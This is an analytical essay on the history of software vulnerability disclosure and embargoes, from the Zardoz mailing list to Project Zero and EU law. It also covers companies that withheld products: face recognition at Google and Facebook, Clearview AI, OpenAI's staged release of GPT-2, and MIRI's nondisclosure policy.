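A flaw in a widely used program can let an intruder into any computer that runs it. In the late 1980s, administrators of computers running the Unix operating system shared news of such flaws on private mailing lists. The best known was Security Digest, commonly called Zardoz after the computer that sent it out. Neil Gorsuch, who ran it, wanted to warn administrators of serious dangers before they became common knowledge. Gorsuch (1989), in *Security mailing list*, wrote that he did not believe in "security through obscurity" (relying on attackers' ignorance) but would not spread break-in methods to the world either. He considered his list an excellent compromise.

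The list was an early form of tiered access. Members typically ran computers at a large university or company, or handled security for a manufacturer. Applicants had to write from an address that a public directory listed as their site's contact, or from the main administrator's account there. An administrator's account on a minor workstation was not enough, because intruders could easily take one over. Gorsuch, who had 437 letters waiting in his mailbox, checked applications himself and refused to pay for long-distance calls to confirm identities.

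Members disagreed about how much to tell each other. Dreyfus writes in *The Holy Grail*, a chapter of a book on computer hackers, that some wanted step-by-step explanations so that administrators could test and protect their machines. Others feared a leak and wanted only vague hints. According to Dreyfus, the best hackers could work out a flaw from such a hint within days, if not hours. Most administrators did not belong to the list, and hackers could often still use a flaw months or years after members had described it on Zardoz.

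On 1 February 1990 two young hackers in Melbourne, who called themselves Electron and Phoenix, stole the entire Zardoz archive from a computer at Australia's national research organisation. Electron broke in through a flaw he had read about in an early issue of Zardoz. An administrator noticed him, disconnected him and intercepted the copy he was mailing out, but overlooked another he had left on the machine. Phoenix collected it within hours.

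Dozens of security experts held complete archives, so a thief could get one from a single careless member. The stolen collection covered every major flaw the members had discussed since at least 1988, many of them still unfixed on other people's computers. The victim's own machine was vulnerable to a flaw the list had already described. Gorsuch's checks could keep out impostors but did not make members protect what he sent them.

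### Bugtraq and full disclosure

In 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list that anyone could join. Synack's *From subversives to CEOs* describes it as a major centre of the movement for full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw to everyone at once. The welcome message for new subscribers (Bugtraq 1995) said the list would closely examine flaws in Unix, including how to exploit and repair them, but was not about breaking into systems.

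Supporters of full disclosure defended it on practical grounds as well as on principle. *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?* (Shepherd, 2003) sets out their practical arguments. Publishing a flaw gives a company that fears bad publicity a reason to repair its product quickly. Administrators who know the details can turn off the affected service before a fix exists, and later use the published attack to test the fix. Even if a flaw is kept secret, criminals may already know about it.

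Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, criticised the practice of publishing attack code in an October 2001 essay called *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Several worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, had recently infected large numbers of machines. In some cases a fix had been available for as long as a year. Culp concluded that publishing attack code did not persuade administrators to install fixes and only made attacks easier. His evidence for the first point was good, but his evidence for the second was weaker because it did not show that the worms' creators had needed the published code.

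Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* recounts that the researcher David Litchfield demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's database software at a conference in 2002. A worm called Slammer later infected 75,000 users within minutes, and Litchfield came to think that its creator might have used his code as a template. He then questioned whether publishing sample code was always worth the harm.

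Even Bugtraq's readers disagreed about whether to publish everything at once. In December 1994 one of them, Pete Hartman, asked who would join a separate list to debate disclosure. Hartman (1994), in *disclosure list announcement*, counted 25 replies. Only two opposed full disclosure, but the largest group with an opinion, seven people, wanted it timed or in stages. Three more wanted full details without ready-made attacks, and another three wanted unconditional disclosure. The sample was tiny and made up of volunteers for a debate, but it suggests that some people who found flaws supported a delay years before software companies tried to impose one.

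### Five days, then forty-five

In June 2000, a researcher who used the name rain forest puppy published a set of terms for disclosing software flaws. Companies kept complaining that people who found flaws had given them no chance to respond, or had broken some unwritten rule about notice. *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000) said that nobody else had to follow the policy, but its creator would use it from then on.

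The second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000), came out that October, after more than 400 suggestions. It gave the maintainer of a product five working days to answer a report, and stated that maintainers who wanted longer were not technically entitled to any time at all. After answering, the maintainer had to update the finder at least every five working days. The finder had to help reproduce the problem and was encouraged to delay publication if the maintainer gave reasonable grounds. If the maintainer stopped responding, the finder could publish. The policy set no deadline for the repair itself.

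The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of flaws and passes them to manufacturers, went further. From 9 October 2000 it would publish each flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. CERT/CC (2000) argued that large organisations would find even 45 days hard to meet, that a shorter period would not realistically help, and that announcing a flaw nobody was exploiting might harm the public. But it also argued that keeping flaws quiet until a fix appeared did not work, because finders who expected no responsible publication often felt they had to go public to force the manufacturer to act.

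CERT/CC would publish before its deadline if attackers were already using the flaw, and after it if the repair required changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It would not distribute attack code, because in its experience such code harmed far more people than it helped. It could also tell selected outsiders about a flaw before publishing it. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a later version of the rule, says that CERT/CC generally informs trusted parties who can help with the solution, its sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk.

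Some companies sold early warnings about flaws. Internet Security Systems, a security firm, adopted a policy in 2002 of telling its paying subscribers about a flaw one day after it told the manufacturer. Shepherd objected that a criminal could subscribe too. The warnings would leave out technical details but still reveal which part of a product to examine.

### The vendors' rules

The researchers Christey and Wysopal (2002) tried to turn these customs into a common standard by submitting a draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. According to eWeek's *OIS Tackles Vulnerability Reporting*, the draft called for manufacturers to update the person who found a flaw every seven days and try to fix it within thirty. Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft. IT World Canada reports that IETF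 members resented receiving it without prior consultation, and that Russ Cooper, who moderated a mailing list on Windows security, thought it was too controversial.

Software companies then took the lead. Eleven founding members, including Microsoft, Oracle and Symantec, announced the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS) on 26 September 2002, according to Internet News' *New Industry Group to Pen Bug-Reporting Standards* (2002). Wysopal's employer, the consultancy @stake, was also a member. Datamation's *draft vuln warning guidelines released* reports that the group's first draft proposed binding arbitration when a company and a researcher could not agree. The guidelines of July 2003 gave companies seven days to respond and thirty to find a fix. Whoever found the flaw would then wait another thirty days before releasing details such as attack code.

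Many researchers rejected the guidelines. Thor Larholm of the consultancy PivX told IT World Canada that they were written "by vendors for vendors" and gave most researchers no reason to follow them. Culp replied that the timetable put pressure on companies, because anyone could hold them to it. A year later, *OIS Fights Internet Danger* (Fisher, 2004) reported that the group's request for comments had prompted researchers to urge each other not to adopt the policy. Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, accused the group of wanting Congress to make the rules law. Wysopal denied this and said the document called for self-regulation.

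The researchers objected more to who had written the rules than to the time limits in them. The OIS gave manufacturers thirty days to produce a fix, which was stricter than CERT/CC's rule. The extra thirty days it gave users to install the fix later became normal practice at one of the most aggressive finders of flaws. But the OIS represented the companies under pressure, and it was asking researchers it did not employ to give up their only means of applying that pressure, so it had little legitimacy, in the sociological sense, among the people whose restraint it needed.

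### How a deadline binds both sides

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Its standard deadline for fixing a flaw is 90 days.

1. The team reports a flaw privately, and the date of the report fixes the date of publication. The manufacturer cannot later say that it had no warning.
2. Until then the team keeps the technical details to itself, although publishing at once would bring it credit. The manufacturer uses the time to confirm the flaw and to write and test a fix.
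3. If the fix appears in time, the team waits another 30 days before it publishes the details, so that users can install it. The team added this step in 2021.
4. A manufacturer that needs slightly longer can get up to 14 more days if it expects to finish within them.
5. If there is still no fix, the team publishes anyway. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days.

The earlier steps depend on the last one, publishing on a fixed date. A manufacturer that expects another extension has little reason to hurry, and a finder who grants one to a powerful company will get the same request from the others. The finder has to keep to the date too. If Project Zero published early without cause, manufacturers would have less reason to cooperate with it, and other researchers could point to the broken promise. No contract enforces any of this, so each side relies on the other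 wanting to cooperate on future reports.

In early 2015 the team enforced its deadline by releasing details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to fix it. Microsoft objected that the team had put customers at risk by not waiting two more days. Project Zero responded the following month by introducing the 14-day extension, but it still threatened to publish flaws that weren't fixed in time.

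Google competes with many of the companies whose products the team examines, which is a reason to doubt the team's neutrality. Applying the same deadline to Google's products partly addresses this concern, but it does not show that the team chooses its targets evenly.

### Does publication speed up repairs?

The economist Ashish Arora and three colleagues tested the main argument for deadlines in a study published in *Information Systems Research* in 2010. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq, and compared how quickly manufacturers released fixes before and after a flaw became public. Publication multiplied the chance of a fix appearing at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For example, if the chance of a fix on any given day rose from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent, the time needed to fix half of all flaws would fall from about 69 days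 to about 27. Makers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, released fixes faster than makers of closed software, and manufacturers fixed severe flaws sooner than less severe ones.

This was an observational study, and flaws that become public early may differ from those that stay secret. For example, a flaw that many people can find may also be easier to repair. The result did hold in a second set of data. The study measured the release of fixes, which don't protect users until they install them.

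In an earlier study, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang recorded attacks using honeypots, which are computers set up to attract them. When a manufacturer fixed a flaw that had not been public, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. Fixing a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. The jump probably occurred because attackers can use a fix to find the flaw, then exploit it against anyone who has not installed the update.

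Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021, according to figures it published in February 2022. Manufacturers had fixed 93.4 per cent of them, decided not to fix 14, and left 11 open. Repairs took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. From 2019 to 2021, Microsoft averaged 83 days, Apple 69, Google 44, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 25.

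These numbers show that most manufacturers can meet the deadline, but no comparison group received reports without a deadline. Companies may also handle a report from Google before an equally serious one from a stranger. Microsoft's average of 83 days suggests that some companies treat a deadline as a target. If so, a shorter deadline would produce faster repairs, at least until engineers were working as fast as they could.

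### One embargo that held and one that broke

In 2008 Dan Kaminsky discovered a flaw in the Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Almost every manufacturer of network software had to repair its own version, and the first to release a fix would reveal the flaw in all the others. Duo describes an emergency meeting of just 16 people at Microsoft's headquarters. The manufacturers worked in secret, and nothing leaked before they released their fixes together on 8 July. The details leaked on a blog 13 days later, before Kaminsky could present them at a conference, so administrators had less time to install the fixes than he had planned.

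In 2009, the embargo on another widespread flaw ended before the flaw was fixed. Marsh Ray and Steve Dispensa of PhoneFactor had found a weakness in TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. They quietly told its developers and companies such as Google and Mozilla. While the group was still working on a fix, Martin Rex, an engineer at the software company SAP, described the problem on a public IETF mailing list. Within days, someone had a working attack against Twitter. The replacement for the faulty protocol did not come until 2010.

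Rex had apparently found the problem himself, so better discipline inside the group would not have prevented this. The repair also required changing a standard, and CERT/CC allows more than 45 days in such cases. Flaws in standards need the longest secrecy but are hard to keep secret, because the people who could repair them work in public and many of them might notice the flaw on their own.

Insiders have broken embargoes too. Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in advance so that they can prepare protection for their customers. In 2012 demonstration code from this programme appeared on a Chinese-language forum. As with Zardoz, each additional member could help protect more people but could also leak.

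### More finders and more reports

AI tools first added to the number of bad reports. Curl, a program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were worthless text from AI models. Only about one report in twenty had turned out to describe a real vulnerability. Curl stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

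The reports then improved, which created a harder problem. Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer, wrote in spring 2026 that the kernel's security list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week in 2025. Most of the new reports were correct, he wrote, and the team had to recruit more maintainers. Almost every day, two people using different tools reported the same flaw, which had not happened before.

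Anthropic's figures show how far repairs could fall behind. In April 2026 the company announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of them, partly because the findings were so recent. People had to check each flaw before reporting it, and many maintainers had barely had time to start. But a company can add computers to search for more flaws, while the number of people who understand an old piece of software well enough to repair it grows slowly, if at all. Anthropic therefore had to keep details of most of its findings secret, and its collection was far larger than the Zardoz archive.

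Finding a flaw can now take very little time. In April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed a flaw that had been in Linux for nine years. One of its researchers had suspected a weakness in part of the code, and an AI-assisted search found it in about an hour. That spring another researcher reported a critical flaw in a company's online shop and learned that ten people had already reported it within about six weeks.

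An embargo is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw first. If other people find it independently and at random, at an average rate of r per day, the chance that at least one does so during an embargo of D days is 1 − e^(−rD). When someone finds the flaw about once a year, the chance over 90 days is 22 per cent. At the rate in the shop's case, ten people in 42 days, it is practically certain over 90 days and still 81 per cent over seven. That flaw was probably much easier to find than most, and its finders were honest enough to report it. But when rediscovery is that common, a shorter deadline only reduces the time in which a few people know about the flaw and everyone else does not, and cannot keep it secret.

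The time between a fix and an attack has also shrunk. A skilled person used to need days or weeks to work out what flaw a fix repaired. In one test in 2026, a researcher with an AI model took 30 minutes to turn a public description of fixes for React, a popular toolkit for building websites, into an attack that could make a test site stop responding. That attack was fairly simple, and more complicated flaws take longer. Still, the result weakens the assumption behind Project Zero's extra 30 days, because withholding the technical details protects users much less if an attacker can recover them from the fix.

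### A Linux embargo that lasted hours

Flaws in Linux are especially hard to keep under embargo because its developers work in public. After they write a fix for the kernel, each distribution, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, has to prepare its own update. The distributions share a private mailing list where they can agree to keep a flaw secret for a short time.

At the end of April 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported two flaws to the Linux kernel's security team. Together, the flaws let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux computer take complete control of it. Kim submitted fixes publicly and informed the Linux distributions' mailing list on 7 May, with an agreed embargo of five days. Within hours, someone outside the agreement published details of one flaw. Kim consulted the distributions and then released everything, including a working demonstration.

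No distribution had an update ready. Microsoft reported limited attacks within a day. Kim's full publication gave attackers more help, but one flaw was already public, and administrators at least learned which components to turn off. The episode does not show whether a shorter embargo would have worked, since this one was only five days long and failed on the first day.

### Shorter deadlines or longer ones

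Some security researchers concluded from such cases that 90 days had become indefensible. They argue that if several people have found a flaw, at least one may be hostile, and the embargo then protects that person's advantage. In their view, a deadline of a week or less would force manufacturers to treat every critical flaw as an emergency and let administrators take precautions sooner.

Maintainers have good reasons to resist short deadlines. Many work on open-source software in their spare time and cannot deal with a hundred valid reports from a company in seven days. In 2000 CERT/CC thought that a deadline shorter than 45 days would not make large organisations any faster. Haste also produces bad fixes. In 2002 Sun Microsystems had to recall faulty fixes for a flaw in its Solaris operating system, according to Shepherd. And since attackers can now use any fix to find the flaw quickly,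 frequent rushed updates could leave users who are slow to install them, such as hospitals, more exposed.

Both arguments may be right about different flaws. A company with a large security staff can reasonably face a short deadline for a flaw that common AI tools find easily. A longer deadline makes more sense for a flaw that took months of unusual work to discover in software that two volunteers maintain. But nobody can haggle over a single deadline for all flaws, such as 90 days, which is why it put pressure on companies. Finders could reduce the conflict by including a tested fix in their reports, which would save maintainers time. AI models can help write those fixes as well.

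### From custom to law

At first, courts and police sided mainly with companies and agencies that wanted silence. In 2008 three MIT students planned a conference talk about weaknesses in the Boston transit authority's tickets. The authority obtained a restraining order days before the talk, although the students had met its representatives and planned to withhold some details. But the authority had attached their slides to its complaint, and the slides ended up online. Duo notes that the students had given only about two weeks' notice, which was short by the standards of the time.

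Coordinated disclosure gained formal recognition in 2014, when the International Organization for Standardization published guidelines on how manufacturers should receive reports of flaws and announce fixes. The guidelines, which Microsoft had worked on, were voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 made some duties compulsory for companies that sell products with digital components. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the starting date for these reporting duties.

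From December 2027, manufacturers must also adopt a policy on coordinated disclosure and publish information about flaws they have fixed. The Act sets no general deadline for making flaws public and does not require independent finders to keep them secret. Project Zero's 90-day deadline therefore remains a private rule.

China also restricts the people who find flaws. Under rules in force since September 2021, manufacturers must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and researchers generally may not publish them before a fix exists. That December, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months. One of the company's engineers had found a severe flaw in Log4j, widely used open-source software. The company had told the software's maintainers in the United States, as is customary in coordinated disclosure, but had not promptly told the ministry.

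While the European law was still a draft, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against its 24-hour rule. They warned that many government agencies would get a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse and intruders could steal. Legislators kept the rule but let the national team that receives a report delay passing it on in exceptional cases. The rule covers only flaws that someone is already exploiting, so the list should be much smaller than the critics' worst case, though it will still need better protection than the archive that two Melbourne hackers copied in 1990.

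## Technology companies that held back a product: face recognition and GPT-2

People who keep a software flaw secret are usually waiting for a fix, but the products that Google and OpenAI held back worked as intended and needed no repair. Their delay could help only if somebody used the time, for instance to pass a law or learn to detect misuse, before another developer built the same thing.

### Face search at Google and Facebook

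Google withheld a tool that let someone photograph a stranger and find that person on the internet. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* reports that Eric Schmidt, who led the company until 2011 and then chaired it, first connected the decision with complaints about Google's record on privacy, including its social network Buzz. In May 2011 he gave another reason, calling the growing accuracy of face recognition "very concerning", and said Google was unlikely to build a database of faces. According to Newser's *Google* (2011), he also predicted that some other company would "cross that line".

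On 31 May Schmidt told a technology conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." He believed it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog quoted these remarks in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* but put little trust in them, because it thought Google's actions mattered more than his words.

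The tool was not very reliable. The Star Tribune reported that Schmidt told an audience in Minnesota it had a 50 per cent chance of identifying someone from a front-on photograph if at least 13 pictures of that person were online. That would have been poor evidence in court, but a stalker could still have used the tool by checking the name it suggested. Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote a book on face recognition, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that such a tool would let a stranger who bumped into you on a train find out who you were and attack you by name online.

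Facebook was less open about its own tool. Hill reported in 2023 that an engineer there had worn a smartphone on the brim of a baseball cap in early 2017 that spoke the names of colleagues he looked at. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarises her findings. Andrew Bosworth, later the company's chief technology officer, told staff at an internal meeting in 2021 that a device able to name someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and that wide access to it was "a debate we need to have with the public". The public did not know about the prototype and so could not debate it.

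That November Facebook shut down the feature that suggested names for faces in users' photographs and promised to delete the face data of more than a billion people. It kept the underlying code, and SiliconANGLE (2023) notes that this left the company free to return to face recognition when the public was more willing to accept it.

### The method was already public

Both companies withheld the product but published much of the method. Facebook's researchers described a system called DeepFace in 2014, and Google's described FaceNet in 2015. FaceNet turns each photograph of a face into a list of 128 numbers, which one can think of as a position in space. The training program repeatedly takes three photographs: a and p show the same person, and n shows someone else. If f(x) is the position of photograph x, the program adjusts the system until

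‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The double bars measure distance, and α is a small safety margin. The rule places photographs of the same person close together and photographs of other people further away. To identify a stranger, the system calculates the new photograph's position and looks for the nearest photographs in its collection. Google's researchers reported that FaceNet correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person for 99.63 per cent of the pairs in a standard test set.

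Someone who had read these papers mainly needed a large collection of faces with names attached. Facebook's users had already put one online.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a small New York company founded in 2017, collected these photographs by scraping, or using programs to download material from websites automatically. Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?* describes how the company took pictures from Facebook, Instagram and other sites without permission. A customer uploads a photograph and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends and home address, Hill told Fresh Air.

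When Hill exposed Clearview in January 2020, it had about three billion images. It has since advertised a database of over 40 billion. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using it in the year before Hill's report. Google, Facebook and Twitter demanded that Clearview stop scraping their sites. The company replied that it was only doing with faces what Google's search engine does with web pages.

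Clearview's technical founder, Hoan Ton-That, was a programmer with no background in face recognition, though Hill told Tate (2023) that she had expected to find a mastermind. He built on papers and code that researchers had made public. Google and Facebook could therefore keep their own products off the market but had little hope of keeping out a newcomer willing to ignore websites' terms of use. Clearview also had less to lose than they did, because it had no well-known brand and did not have a billion users who might object.

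### What regulators and courts did

Canadian regulators concluded in February 2021 that Clearview had broken the country's privacy laws. Later that year, Australia's regulator ordered it to stop collecting Australians' faces. Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros in 2022. France imposed a further 5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying with the first decision, and the Netherlands fined it 30.5 million in 2024. A regulator has little power over a foreign company that has no local office and disputes that the law applies to it.

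In May 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023 because the company served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies, but a higher tribunal sided with the Commissioner in 2025. The case reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026. The campaign group Privacy International argued that working for foreign police does not exempt a company from British data protection law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The law covers a company abroad only if its service monitors people's behaviour. Clearview argued that its service does not, and that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

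In the United States, the most effective law was a 2008 Illinois statute that requires companies to get consent before they collect face data. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under it, and in a May 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling its face database to most private businesses nationwide. It also agreed not to serve Illinois police for five years.

Separate lawsuits on behalf of people in the database led to an unusual settlement. Clearview could not afford large damages, so the victims would receive a 23 per cent stake in the company, and their compensation would depend on its success. A federal appeals court rejected the settlement in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges wanted the agreement of someone who represented people across the country before a court approved such "meager" benefits. Bilyk (2026),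 in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, adds that the judges thought the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a big payment.

The company stayed in business despite all of this. That same month, Cushing and Masnick of the news site Techdirt listed the US immigration agency among the company's customers.

### Did the restraint buy time?

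Clearview was founded six years after Schmidt's announcement, and the public learned what it was doing nearly nine years after the announcement. Google's restraint does not account for all of that delay, because the company's 2011 tool failed half the time even under good conditions, and the large improvements in accuracy came in about 2014. But Google had hundreds of millions of users, so even a mediocre product could have made searching for strangers a normal habit. The restraint probably did more to keep face search from ordinary people than from the police.

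Legislators made little use of the delay. Illinois had acted three years before Schmidt spoke, and Congress passed no general law on face recognition afterwards. The European Union did adopt strict rules on biometric data in 2016, as part of a wider reform of privacy law. Schmidt had clearly warned the public, but Hill told Tech Policy Press in *Your Face Belongs to Us* that people were shocked in 2020, partly because they thought face recognition didn't work very well. Neither company had given outsiders a demonstration or test results that might have corrected that belief.

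Anyone can now buy access to the tool. In a talk reported by Harvard (2023), Hill uploaded her own photograph to PimEyes, a subscription service, which found more than a dozen other pictures of her and none of anyone else. At the same event, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain asked who would have favoured using Clearview to identify the rioters who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, or Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine so that their families could bury them. He said such uses "complicate the story". Google's decision had also delayed these benefits, and nobody outside the company had a say in that either.

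### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2. It had learned from the text of eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. About half its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, but it made mistakes such as describing fires under water.

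OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four misuses that the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2 and a paper about the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

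OpenAI then adopted staged release, publishing weaker versions of a system first and stronger ones later. It measured the versions by their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes; the two largest models, for selected partners only |
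| August | 774 million | A standard contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Between releases, outside partners could study the larger models while OpenAI watched how people used the smaller ones. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72 per cent of readers in one group thought GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen the best of GPT-2's articles, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make the model write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and other extremists.

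Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its detection program caught about 95 per cent of text from the largest model. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and that one text in a hundred came from a machine. Out of 10,000 texts, it would flag 95 written by machine and 495 written by people, so only about one flag in six would be correct. In its August update, OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent accurate.

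The Cornell team also asked people to rate the text's credibility out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because the last increase was so small. Staging the release had the advantage of letting the company measure how much additional danger each larger version brought before deciding on the next.

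### The students who rebuilt it

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Some also copied its caution. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington initially withheld the largest version of their model, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own. But Hagendorff points out that free websites already let anyone generate text with such models.

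Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had rebuilt the full model and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He now thought that undermining the company's restraint over a fairly harmless model would make it harder for anyone to hold back a dangerous one. His copy may not have been much of a threat, since he admitted in an *Addendum* to his announcement that he had lacked some details of OpenAI's method and had made beginner's mistakes in testing his model.

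Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their version later that August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They had no previous experience with language models. They adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI's paper had described. Google supplied the computing, which would have cost about 50,000 dollars at commercial prices. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report that their model performed similarly to OpenAI's on most tests. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, which it wasn't, and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect fake text.

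By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its timetable to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The last months of withholding therefore served more as practice for later releases than as protection against misuse.

### Little misuse, and several explanations

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam, but no sign that they had done it. It also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

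Supporters could credit the delay for this result, and critics could say there had been nothing to fear. Events after November favour the critics, at least on GPT-2 itself. Anyone could then download the full model, yet Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 375* (Clark 2024) that the predicted misuses mostly came much later and with far better systems. He concludes that OpenAI foresaw the right misuses but expected them too soon. It had imagined a skilled and well-funded opponent like itself. Abuse became widespread only when simple interfaces let people without technical skill use the models, and much of it was low-grade content produced for money.

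Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies, because researchers wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown students' subtitle, *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, partly supports this, but he can't know how many groups would have built similar models anyway. His stronger argument is that training became much cheaper. He estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes how cheaply anyone could train the smallest version by then. Even perfect secrecy about the original would have lost most of its value within those five years.

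### Precaution or publicity?

Many academics disliked the decision from the start. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. OpenAI had added to the suspicion by giving a demonstration version to selected news outlets but not to most of the researchers who doubted the danger.

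The online magazine *The Gradient* published an open letter asking for the model's release and an article defending OpenAI. The article, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that fake text had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to start considering how others might use their models. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute, praised the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark answered that OpenAI was setting a precedent for handling high-stakes research, and that the field would need such precedents if it ever built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can).

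OpenAI's conduct fits a mixture of motives. It shared the full GPT-2 model with outside researchers within three months and released it publicly within nine, which a company protecting a lead would have had little reason to do. But withholding the model also brought the company a great deal of attention. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only as a service on its own computers and never released the model, which protected its income as well as limiting misuse.

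OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" that came from expecting a sudden leap to general intelligence. Miles Brundage, a former employee who had worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting history. He said that this expectation had played no part and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Brundage worried OpenAI's new account would make people demand overwhelming proof of danger before delaying a release.

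OpenAI's 2019 announcement supports Brundage's view, since it listed ordinary misuses such as spam and did not mention a sudden leap. Clark's remark about general intelligence shows that OpenAI was also practicing for more powerful systems, but it could do so without expecting them to arrive suddenly.

Developers continued to stage releases after the argument about GPT-2. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model for four months in 2026, according to *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026). Staging works only if the developer can keep the unreleased version secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, and someone leaked the model itself 12 days later.

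The developer also chooses who gets early access, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, so a partner may fear losing that access if it publishes embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the partners instead.

### An institute that withheld its ideas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, went further than OpenAI. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. He feared that ideas for making AI safe might also help others build powerful AI sooner. He also wanted researchers to think freely, without first asking whether each idea was safe to publish. He expected their early results to be of little use to anyone else.

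In December 2020 Malo Bourgon wrote on the institute's behalf that the research programme behind the policy had "largely failed", meaning that Soares and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. The institute later turned mostly to policy and public communication. Because it had withheld ideas rather than a product, outsiders could not tell whether any of them were dangerous, whether the programme deserved to be abandoned, or whether criticism from other researchers might have exposed its problems sooner.

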